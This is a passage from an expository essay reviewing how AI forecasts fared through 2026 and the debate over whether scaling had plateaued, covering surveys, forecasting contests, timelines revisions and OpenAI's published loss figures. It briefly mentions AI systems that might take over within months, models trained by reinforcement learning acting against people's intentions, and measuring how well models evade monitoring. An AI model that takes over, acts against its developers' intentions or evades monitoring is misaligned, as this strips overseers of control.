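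In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, repeating most of the questions from the survey fourteen months earlier. The researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, compared with 2060 in the earlier survey. They gave a 10% chance that this would happen by 2027, according to the journal version of the paper.

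A change of 13 years in 14 months suggests that the earlier answers had left something out and were never very firm. AI Impacts also asked a similar-sounding set of questions about when every occupation would become fully automatable and, as in earlier years, received very different answers. The specific milestones are easier to check. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* lists estimates of 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish and 27 years for solving a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a mathematical institute offered a million dollars each in 2000.

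### What language researchers thought of scale

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports a survey from May and June 2022 that asked researchers in natural language processing about a strong version of the scaling hypothesis. The statement was that scaling up established techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in the field. Of those who took a side, 17% agreed. On average, respondents guessed that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest gap between predicted and actual agreement in the survey.

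The researchers who did not believe in scale therefore greatly overestimated how many people disagreed with them. Half the respondents thought that explicit linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of other built-in assumptions designed by experts. Yet 57% agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence.

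The sample has some weaknesses. Michael and colleagues based their results on 327 people who had published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans made up 58% of the sample, compared with 35% of the members of the main professional association, and people from Asia and the Pacific made up 8%, compared with 26%. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter. Correcting for this might change the 17% somewhat, but the sample would have to be very unrepresentative for the field to have been evenly split.

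The 83% rejected a claim about practically every problem and about techniques that already existed in 2022, and developers have since added other kinds of training, so it would be unfair to count their answer as a failed forecast. Someone could have disagreed with the statement and still expected GPT-4. The survey contains one prediction with a date. About 61% thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from specific results in linguistics or cognitive science from the past 50 years. This surprised Michael and colleagues, since the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to fit that description.

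### Steinhardt's contest

Survey respondents predict dates that may be decades away, and they lose nothing by being wrong. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, wanted forecasts he could check within a year. In August 2021 he organised a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, with a prize pool of $5,000 for each question. He asked forecasters to predict the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

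Two of the tests, MMLU and MATH, were for language models. Experts in each subject would get about 90% on MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions. MATH consists of problems from contests for the best high school mathematicians in the United States, and a model has to produce the answer itself. Computer science students given an hour and no calculator scored between 40% and 90% on a sample of 20 problems. The best model scored about 7%. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms rather than just scale.

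Each forecaster gave a best guess and a probability for every range of scores. If such forecasts are well calibrated, about half of the results are above the median of the forecast distribution, and about one in twenty is above its 95th percentile.

| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Both results were much higher than the forecasters had thought likely. According to Planned Obsolescence, they had considered it extremely unlikely that any model would exceed 20% on MATH. Their forecasts for the other two tests were more accurate. Programs that recognise actions in short videos improved somewhat faster than forecast, and programs that recognise images altered to cause errors improved somewhat more slowly.

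The MATH result depended on a single paper. On 29 June 2022, one day before the deadline, Google published Minerva, a version of its language model PaLM with further training on mathematical text. Minerva scored 50.3%. The best previously published score was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentions an unpublished result of around 20%. If Google had published two days later, the forecast of 13% would have looked slightly too high.

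The size of the error on MATH is therefore partly due to timing. But the same forecasters expected 52% by June 2025, so Minerva's result came about three years earlier than they expected. Timing does not explain the error on MMLU, because Chinchilla had reached 68% months before the deadline. Minerva's result also supports part of the argument in the MATH paper. Google started from a very large model, but it also trained the model on specialised text, had it write out its reasoning, and took the most common answer from many attempts.

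Several people defended the forecasters. When the contest began, they had only a few MATH results to work with, mainly from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it is hard to predict from weak models' low scores when scores will start rising quickly. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution they could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought this might be why the MMLU result fell outside his stated range.

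The software cannot explain the error in the MATH forecast, though. Lifland had published a separate forecast for MATH without complaining of that limit, and the result was even further outside his forecast. He later estimated a 90% chance that the result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have drawn any curve. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026. The group used software that had no such limit, yet Minerva's score in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026.

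Having few data points is a reason to be uncertain, and a very uncertain forecaster would have assigned more than a tiny probability to a score of 50%. Scores had also risen quickly on other tests. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word, the best score rose from 7.3% in the original paper to 49% within a year.

Steinhardt had expected even less. When he published the forecasts in 2021, he wrote that the forecast of 52% on MATH by 2025 surprised him, and that he was not sure his own range would have gone as high as 50%. He believed he was already more optimistic about progress than most of his colleagues. Nobody can check this because they had not recorded predictions. But when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the benchmark was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

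### A better second year

In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, with his reasons. He did well, with the MATH result (69.6%) at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result (86.4%) at the 66th. Users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did slightly better. The Hypermind contestants did well on MATH but again gave almost no probability to the actual MMLU score. Steinhardt had warned in July that their best guess for MMLU, 72.5%, looked too low, since combining two existing models would already give about 74%.

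Because he had written down his reasons, he could also check whether his reasoning had been correct. He had expected gains on MMLU to come mostly from larger general-purpose models, and GPT-4 set the record without any training for the test. For MATH he had listed several possible improvements, and most of them happened. But his estimate of the gain from larger models left out the extra text that companies would train them on, a surprising omission after the Chinchilla results. He had also assumed that each new system would keep every advantage of the last, but the record-setting version of GPT-4 had further training on only 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

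Two good forecasts are a small sample. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, concludes more broadly from the second year that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting world events in general. The researchers who published forecasts were probably not typical of their profession, and Steinhardt suspected that asking for numbers also made them think harder than they did in hallway conversations.

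### The Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 allows a comparison between superforecasters and specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 participants from the two groups, who made forecasts, argued with one another and could then revise their forecasts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease, and the answers to 38 were known by 2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

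| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached (questions on long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A forecaster who gives something a probability of 25% expects it to happen a quarter of the time, so no single row proves anyone wrong. The rows also aren't independent. All four tests depend on how fast the same kind of model improves, so a forecaster who was mistaken about that would do badly on all of them. Still, the superforecasters were wrong to be consistently more sceptical than the specialists.

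Minerva appeared while the tournament was under way. The superforecasters' initial 95th percentile forecast for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only a little above what Minerva had just scored. They raised their forecasts substantially by the final round. At least one participant cited the failure of the Hypermind forecasts as a warning against underestimating progress.

Both groups also made large errors on green technology, but there they expected too much progress. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The specialists expected machines to capture 600,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 320,000, but the actual figure was 10,000. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. On average, individual forecasters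 did not beat a simple rule that continued the existing trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, but the superforecasters' general skill gave them no advantage over the specialists on language models.

Their estimate of future spending may turn out to be their worst. According to Planned Obsolescence, both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. The specialists started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs a little. Persuasion seems to have made the specialists, who were better informed, less accurate. The review forecast in 2023 that the largest run would probably exceed $1 billion by 2025.

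The question will not resolve until 2030, but OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). At that rate, they take in $180 million in about sixteen hours. Forecasting abilities from a scaling law requires an estimate of the training budget, and an estimate as low as $180 million would make the forecast wrong even if the law were accurate.

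### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, later compared the 421 participants' forecasts with the results.

| Question | At the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
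| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real programming problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

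These forecasts were far more accurate than those for 2022. Two of the five forecasts of test scores were almost exactly right, and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the score to 24% by the time some people answered. Epoch described the OSWorld forecast as fairly close based on a result of 66.3%, but later corrected the result to 72.6%, which makes the forecast a clearer underestimate.

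The errors on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified seem to have had different causes. Epoch read the reasons some respondents gave for their forecasts. On Cybench, many had not extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores in hacking. On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents reasoned that companies trained hard for the test and that scores tend to rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch still found these arguments sound and was not certain why progress had stopped short of 90%.

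Respondents' largest error was on revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and many assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. Even from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, that growth would give at most $19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents underestimated it even though half of them thought that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

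The respondents may have forecast the test scores well because they were unusually interested in AI, or because forecasting a familiar test one year ahead had become easier. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest. In the Persuasion Tournament, too, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to people's views about long-term risks. A good one-year forecast of a test score is therefore weak evidence for the same person's forecast of when AI will transform the world.

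### Mathematics ahead of schedule

Later forecasts were also too low. In August 2025 Benjamin Todd, who had written that year about the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2030, joined an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel predicted. The score was about 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above the panel's average, but models reached 53% by the end of 2025.

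Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. Progress sped up in 2024, but he placed many of his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On many tests, scores follow an S-shaped curve as models improve. Going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to nearly 20%, because both changes roughly double the odds of a correct answer. A forecaster who sees a gain of two percentage points and expects another two will guess too low for most of the climb, and people who saw models score 7% on MATH in 2021 were in the same position.

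Progress on unsolved problems was even less expected. The researchers whom AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize problem in 27 years, in about 2050. Todd reports that the median estimate in a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand researchers was about 2054, despite a year of rapid progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the report on the panel Todd joined, gives the median expert's probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve such a problem as 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027.

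Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the problems in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He names Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, as one of the few people who had predicted anything like this. Schmidt made his prediction in July 2025, and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of language models, called it "pure fantasy".

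Outcomes to which experts give a 10% chance do sometimes happen, and these experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving at least even odds by 2030. But most of them seem to have assumed, as Todd admits to assuming, that there would be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. They were wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive, as in 2016, and about the timing.

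Todd concludes that almost everyone expected slower progress than occurred, especially superforecasters and the public, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly faster progress. He estimates that what the company heads expected in six months usually took six to eighteen. He picked the forecasts himself, and they are mostly about tests and revenue, where progress was quickest. Most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by 2026.

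### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The best-known forecast of fast progress is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In it, AI takes over all programming at a leading company and advances to superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, two of the scenario's writers compared its figures with results in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). They estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario described. By July, with more data, the estimate was about 75%. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

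The estimate depends on how the individual measures are combined. Averaging over single predictions instead of categories gives 75% for 2025, with a median of 84%. The scenario was too slow on revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, according to Todd. He also notes that the scenario was meant to describe the single most likely course of events, and that its writers' median dates were later.

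Those median dates moved several times in 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their dates had moved only slightly earlier and that better evidence had made them somewhat more confident.

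### The revisions of November 2026

Less than three months later they changed their minds. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7. Under even the most aggressive of their August models, the chance of a figure that high by November had been less than 4%. At 1.7, AI's contribution was five months ahead of their own scenario, which had seemed too fast in February.

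Kokotajlo and the other forecasters all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development down. They mean AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it even odds of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass the top experts at virtually every task before 2028. The researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 10% chance that machines would be better and cheaper than people at every possible task by 2027, a similar but stricter milestone.

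Lifland and colleagues got the new dates by keeping the model that had been wrong and selecting only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. With a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, the median date is February 2027. They also tried several simpler methods. Extending the recent rate of progress without further acceleration gives a date in the second half of 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028, though the employees may be exaggerating.

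Much therefore depends on METR's figure for one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true overall pace of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. At the lower end, AI's contribution would be much smaller and the August forecasts would need less revision. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, but they did not expect any errors in the new analysis to change its main conclusions. They could not settle on an explanation of where their model had gone wrong.

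Other people revised their views in the same weeks. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz collected further examples, including Dwarkesh Patel, who had come to expect superintelligence by 2030, and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, who thought AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Most of the revisions responded to the same METR report, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. None of the new dates can be tested before 2027.

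## Fears of a plateau and faster progress, 2024 to 2026

The forecasters who in 2022 expected the largest training run of 2030 to cost at most $180 million underestimated how firmly AI companies would come to believe in scale. OpenAI was acting on that belief before it published a scaling law. It started in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations. In March 2019, a month after GPT-2, it set up a company that could take investors' money and capped the first investors' returns at a hundred times their stake. It said it would need to spend billions of dollars, much of it on computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

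This was still a gamble, since even Amodei, then one of OpenAI's leading researchers, gave scaling about a 50% chance of leading where he hoped. GPT-3 made the bet look much safer, because before training a model, a company could now estimate how well it would predict text, though not how much customers would pay for it.

Rivals took about a year to match GPT-3's size. In 2021 Huawei in China, Naver in South Korea and AI21 Labs in Israel announced models that were about as large or a little larger, and in April 2022 Google presented the much larger PaLM. By then Amodei, Kaplan and several colleagues had left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that Anthropic's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025.

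### The doubts of 2024 and 2025

In November 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied online that there was no wall to progress. A month later Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI, told an AI conference that "pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but the supply of training data from the internet does not.

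OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It was the company's largest model so far, and its price for developers was 30 times GPT-4o's for input text and 15 times for output. Altman warned that it would not set records on benchmarks. Many users liked its writing but thought the improvement small for the price, and OpenAI stopped selling it to developers that summer.

Sara Hooker, who had led research at the AI company Cohere, raised broader doubts in her essay "On the Slow Death of Scaling" (2025). She argued that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changes quickly, and that newer small models often beat much larger old ones. The point about small models is true, and Chinchilla was an early example. But if a small model from 2025 beats a large one from 2022, that is evidence that training methods and data improved, and it does not show that a larger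 model trained with the methods of 2025 would have been no better.

People who spoke of a plateau could mean that loss had stopped falling, that further reductions were no longer worth their cost, or that developers were running out of text. Any one of these can be true without the others. If the largest run costs $100 million and the compute law holds, the next 11% reduction in loss costs $1 billion and the one after that $10 billion, unless computing gets cheaper. A company could run out of money while loss was still falling as the law predicts. The reception of GPT-4.5 is evidence about cost, because customers compared its price with what they got and never saw its loss.

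The worry about text follows from the Chinchilla result that a hundred times as much compute calls for about ten times as much text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would use it up between 2026 and 2032. In DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, whose constants are approximate, the limited supply of text adds about 0.16 to the loss at 1.4 trillion tokens and about 0.04 at 300 trillion. Training on more text could therefore still reduce the loss before the supply ran out, but each additional token would help less.

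Developers can also get more out of each token by choosing text better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took a publicly known training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They could not compare loss because the training text varied. Better text collections were worth as much as 12 times more compute, and better recipes 3.7 times. The largest run used 10¹⁹ operations, some 30,000 times fewer than GPT-3, so the proportions may be different at the scale companies use. If they roughly hold at that scale, though, a count of the remaining tokens exaggerates how close developers were to a limit.

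Outsiders could not check the remaining claim, about loss itself, because the companies kept their models' losses secret. Amodei told Patel that pretraining was still giving gains, but he was raising and spending a great deal of money on the expectation that it would.

### Reinforcement learning as a second thing to scale

Two months before the reports about Orion, OpenAI had announced o1, the first of its "reasoning" models. Its abilities came largely from reinforcement learning. In this method, a developer gives the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a contest math problem or a coding task with tests. The model writes many attempts, each with a long series of intermediate steps. The program marks the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the successful ones more probable. Because the model learns from its own text, a shortage of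 web pages matters less than in pretraining, although someone still has to supply the problems.

OpenAI published two charts with o1. One plots accuracy on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high school students, against the compute used in training, and the other against the compute used while answering. In both, accuracy rises roughly in a straight line, so more compute did help. But the horizontal axis is logarithmic, and Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns that many people got excited because they misread such charts. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten percentage points, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as much compute, which makes large gains expensive.

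Amodei described the same pattern in his 2026 conversation with Patel. He said that the scores of Anthropic's models rise with the logarithm of training time on many reinforcement learning tasks, not just mathematics contests. He also thinks reinforcement learning is repeating the history of pretraining. Companies started with a narrow set of problems, as GPT-1 had started with books, and then added code and many other tasks. He expects this breadth to make the models generalise, as it did with GPT-2. On this view, developers do not need to build a practice environment for every skill, just as they did not need to train GPT-2 on every possible sentence.

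Patel objected that pretraining had well-known public curves covering many orders of magnitude of compute, while reinforcement learning had no published scaling law. The objection is fair, because a few straight lines in companies' announcements are much weaker evidence than the curves of 2020, which outsiders could examine and extrapolate. Amodei himself was less sure about work that no program can check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. He said that a substantial part of what models learned from checkable tasks already carried over to such work, but that he was still unsure whether all of it would.

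Scores did start to rise faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of ability, judging each curve by how well it predicted results it had not been fitted to. On three of the measures, a pair of straight lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. These three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. The fourth is an unusual set of machine learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. It showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

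Part of this acceleration may have been a one-time effect. Suppose a company uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. It can increase the compute for reinforcement learning a hundredfold while only doubling its total. Once the two amounts are equal, reinforcement learning can grow no faster than the company's supply of computers. A contribution to the forum discussion *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that xAI's Grok 4 and perhaps GPT-5 had nearly reached that point. If the acceleration then stopped, it would have brought later progress forward by less than a year.

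After METR's report on Anthropic, nostalgebraist, the blogger who had found the GPT-3 paper disappointing, made a related argument about the most recent speed-up. He pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the overall acceleration of 2024 was an acceleration of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor of about two, but only in late 2025. Many people credited AI coding agents for the later change, but nobody had credited them for the earlier one, because agents were not good enough then. He suggested that both could be the same event, the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. He calls the data sparse and noisy. But if he is right, the acceleration behind the revised forecasts of November 2026 may be a one-time increase, and it would be a mistake to expect it to reinforce itself.

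### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the figures that the plateau debate had lacked. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave the loss of OpenAI's base models, meaning the models after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning, going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested every model on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of 2.7) to about 0.91 for GPT-4 (2.5) and below 0.8 for the most recent models (less than 2.3). Code is more predictable than prose, so these figures cannot be compared with GPT-3's loss of 1.73 on web text.

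Pachocki believes that most other methods in AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a good compressor, which is close to what Mahoney argued in 1999. Pachocki wants companies to use the measure for shared safety standards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that as loss has fallen, models have improved at reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms, found partly by AI, could come as early as 2027. People could match losses to abilities only afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

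Those who had suspected a plateau were partly right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the pretraining stage. The exception was GPT-4.5, which people took as proof of a plateau. It was the only model in those years that OpenAI had made much larger, and its loss fell to about 0.88. The loss of OpenAI's other main models hardly changed, as one would expect if the company was not managing to scale up pretraining.

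Then the loss began to fall quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's 13 models for METR, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. A reduction of 0.1 takes four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. The factor depends on how the lines are drawn, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

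Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If loss is a power law in compute and compute grows by a fixed factor g each year, then

L(t) = L(0) × g^(−αt).

The loss falls by the same percentage each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. Adding a constant for the unpredictable part of the text makes the slowdown stronger.

The exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured on web text in 2020 gives a rough estimate of the compute involved. With that exponent, a fall from 0.93 to 0.908 in a year corresponds to 1.6 times as much compute, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year corresponds to about 45 times as much. The right exponent for OpenAI's code could be quite different, but both figures look odd. Large companies' training budgets had been growing much faster than 1.6 times a year before 2026, and no company can acquire 45 times as many computers in a year. Most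 of the later fall must have come from something besides hardware, or from a backlog.

### Why the line bent

The backlog explanation comes from gw (2026), a pseudonymous forum user, who wrote in *gw's Shortform* that it was common knowledge that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its technical problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements together, and then did several larger training runs on computers it already had. Outsiders usually estimate that the biggest training runs take three or four months, which fits within the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw does not insist that this is what happened, but calls it the explanation to beat and criticises METR for leaving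 it out.

gw's account is about OpenAI, so Anthropic's figures allow a partial test of it. On 4 December, Anthropic published its own curve, running from the first Claude to its latest internal models. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly. METR attributes part of the contrast to the years before 2026, when Anthropic's loss kept falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. This is roughly what one would expect if catching up explained much of OpenAI's sudden break and something else was speeding up both companies. The two companies measured loss on different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

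Faster progress at Anthropic apparently did not come mainly from more computers. According to its co-founder Sam McCandlish, the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). That threshold is about 300 times GPT-3's training compute, but far below outsiders' estimates. Better algorithms and data had contributed more than people thought. This is close to Hooker's point, although it gives little support to her title.

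Some of the bend might come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of text was small. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are fewer and each is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if the model predicts the text equally well. If uncorrected, this change would have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain a drop in 2026.

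The choice of text is a more serious limitation. A company that trains on a larger share of code will get a model that predicts code better, even if the model improves at nothing else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, mentions the share of code as the sort of dull adjustment that may bring future gains. He had argued through 2025 that pretraining was still improving and had merely become boring compared with reinforcement learning. He would also like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the models of 2026 are further along an old scaling law or on a new, lower one.

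### Loss and ability come apart again

Measured ability has not sped up to match the sevenfold acceleration in the fall of loss, as would be expected if lower loss brings greater ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, shows no break in its trend in early 2026, and neither does a similar index from METR. In a research note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use many output tokens, for instance by reasoning at length before answering. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even when its base model's loss has barely changed.

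This would explain both periods. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's scores rose because its models used their tokens better, while loss barely changed. In 2026, loss fell quickly and contributed more of the improvement, so overall scores could keep rising at about the same pace. METR labels the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, and its researchers offer the idea only as a possible explanation.

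The strongest evidence that the two had diverged came from Jared Kaplan, who led the work on OpenAI's scaling laws in 2020 and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and not go past each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. Faisal reports the scores below, which are on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

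| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by at most about 0.002 in loss but by 22 points in ability. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost identical losses, but their ability scores were 130, 133 and 140. A limit on loss would have blocked GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on its capability but no upper bound.

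The same figures explain the disappointment with GPT-4.5. It scored ten points more than GPT-4o, so larger-scale pretraining had made the model considerably better. But o1 had already gained more than fifteen points with no reduction in loss, and people judged GPT-4.5 against the reasoning models. In early 2025, money spent on reinforcement learning improved models more than the same money spent on larger-scale pretraining.

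Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond if loss became a limit. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, he thinks a company could change its training to make the measured loss worse while keeping the model just as strong, at almost no cost. This is more a problem for regulation than for science, since OpenAI had little reason to make its past models look worse than they were. He also fears that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

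Kaplan would keep publishing loss, but he also wants companies to track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

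## Explanations of why larger models kept improving

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the scaling laws they published in January 2020. Researchers have since proposed many, but most came after the results they explain, and it is much easier to fit a theory to a known curve than to predict a number before anyone has measured it. Work on the oldest puzzle, though, began before GPT-1.

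### Why huge networks did not simply memorise

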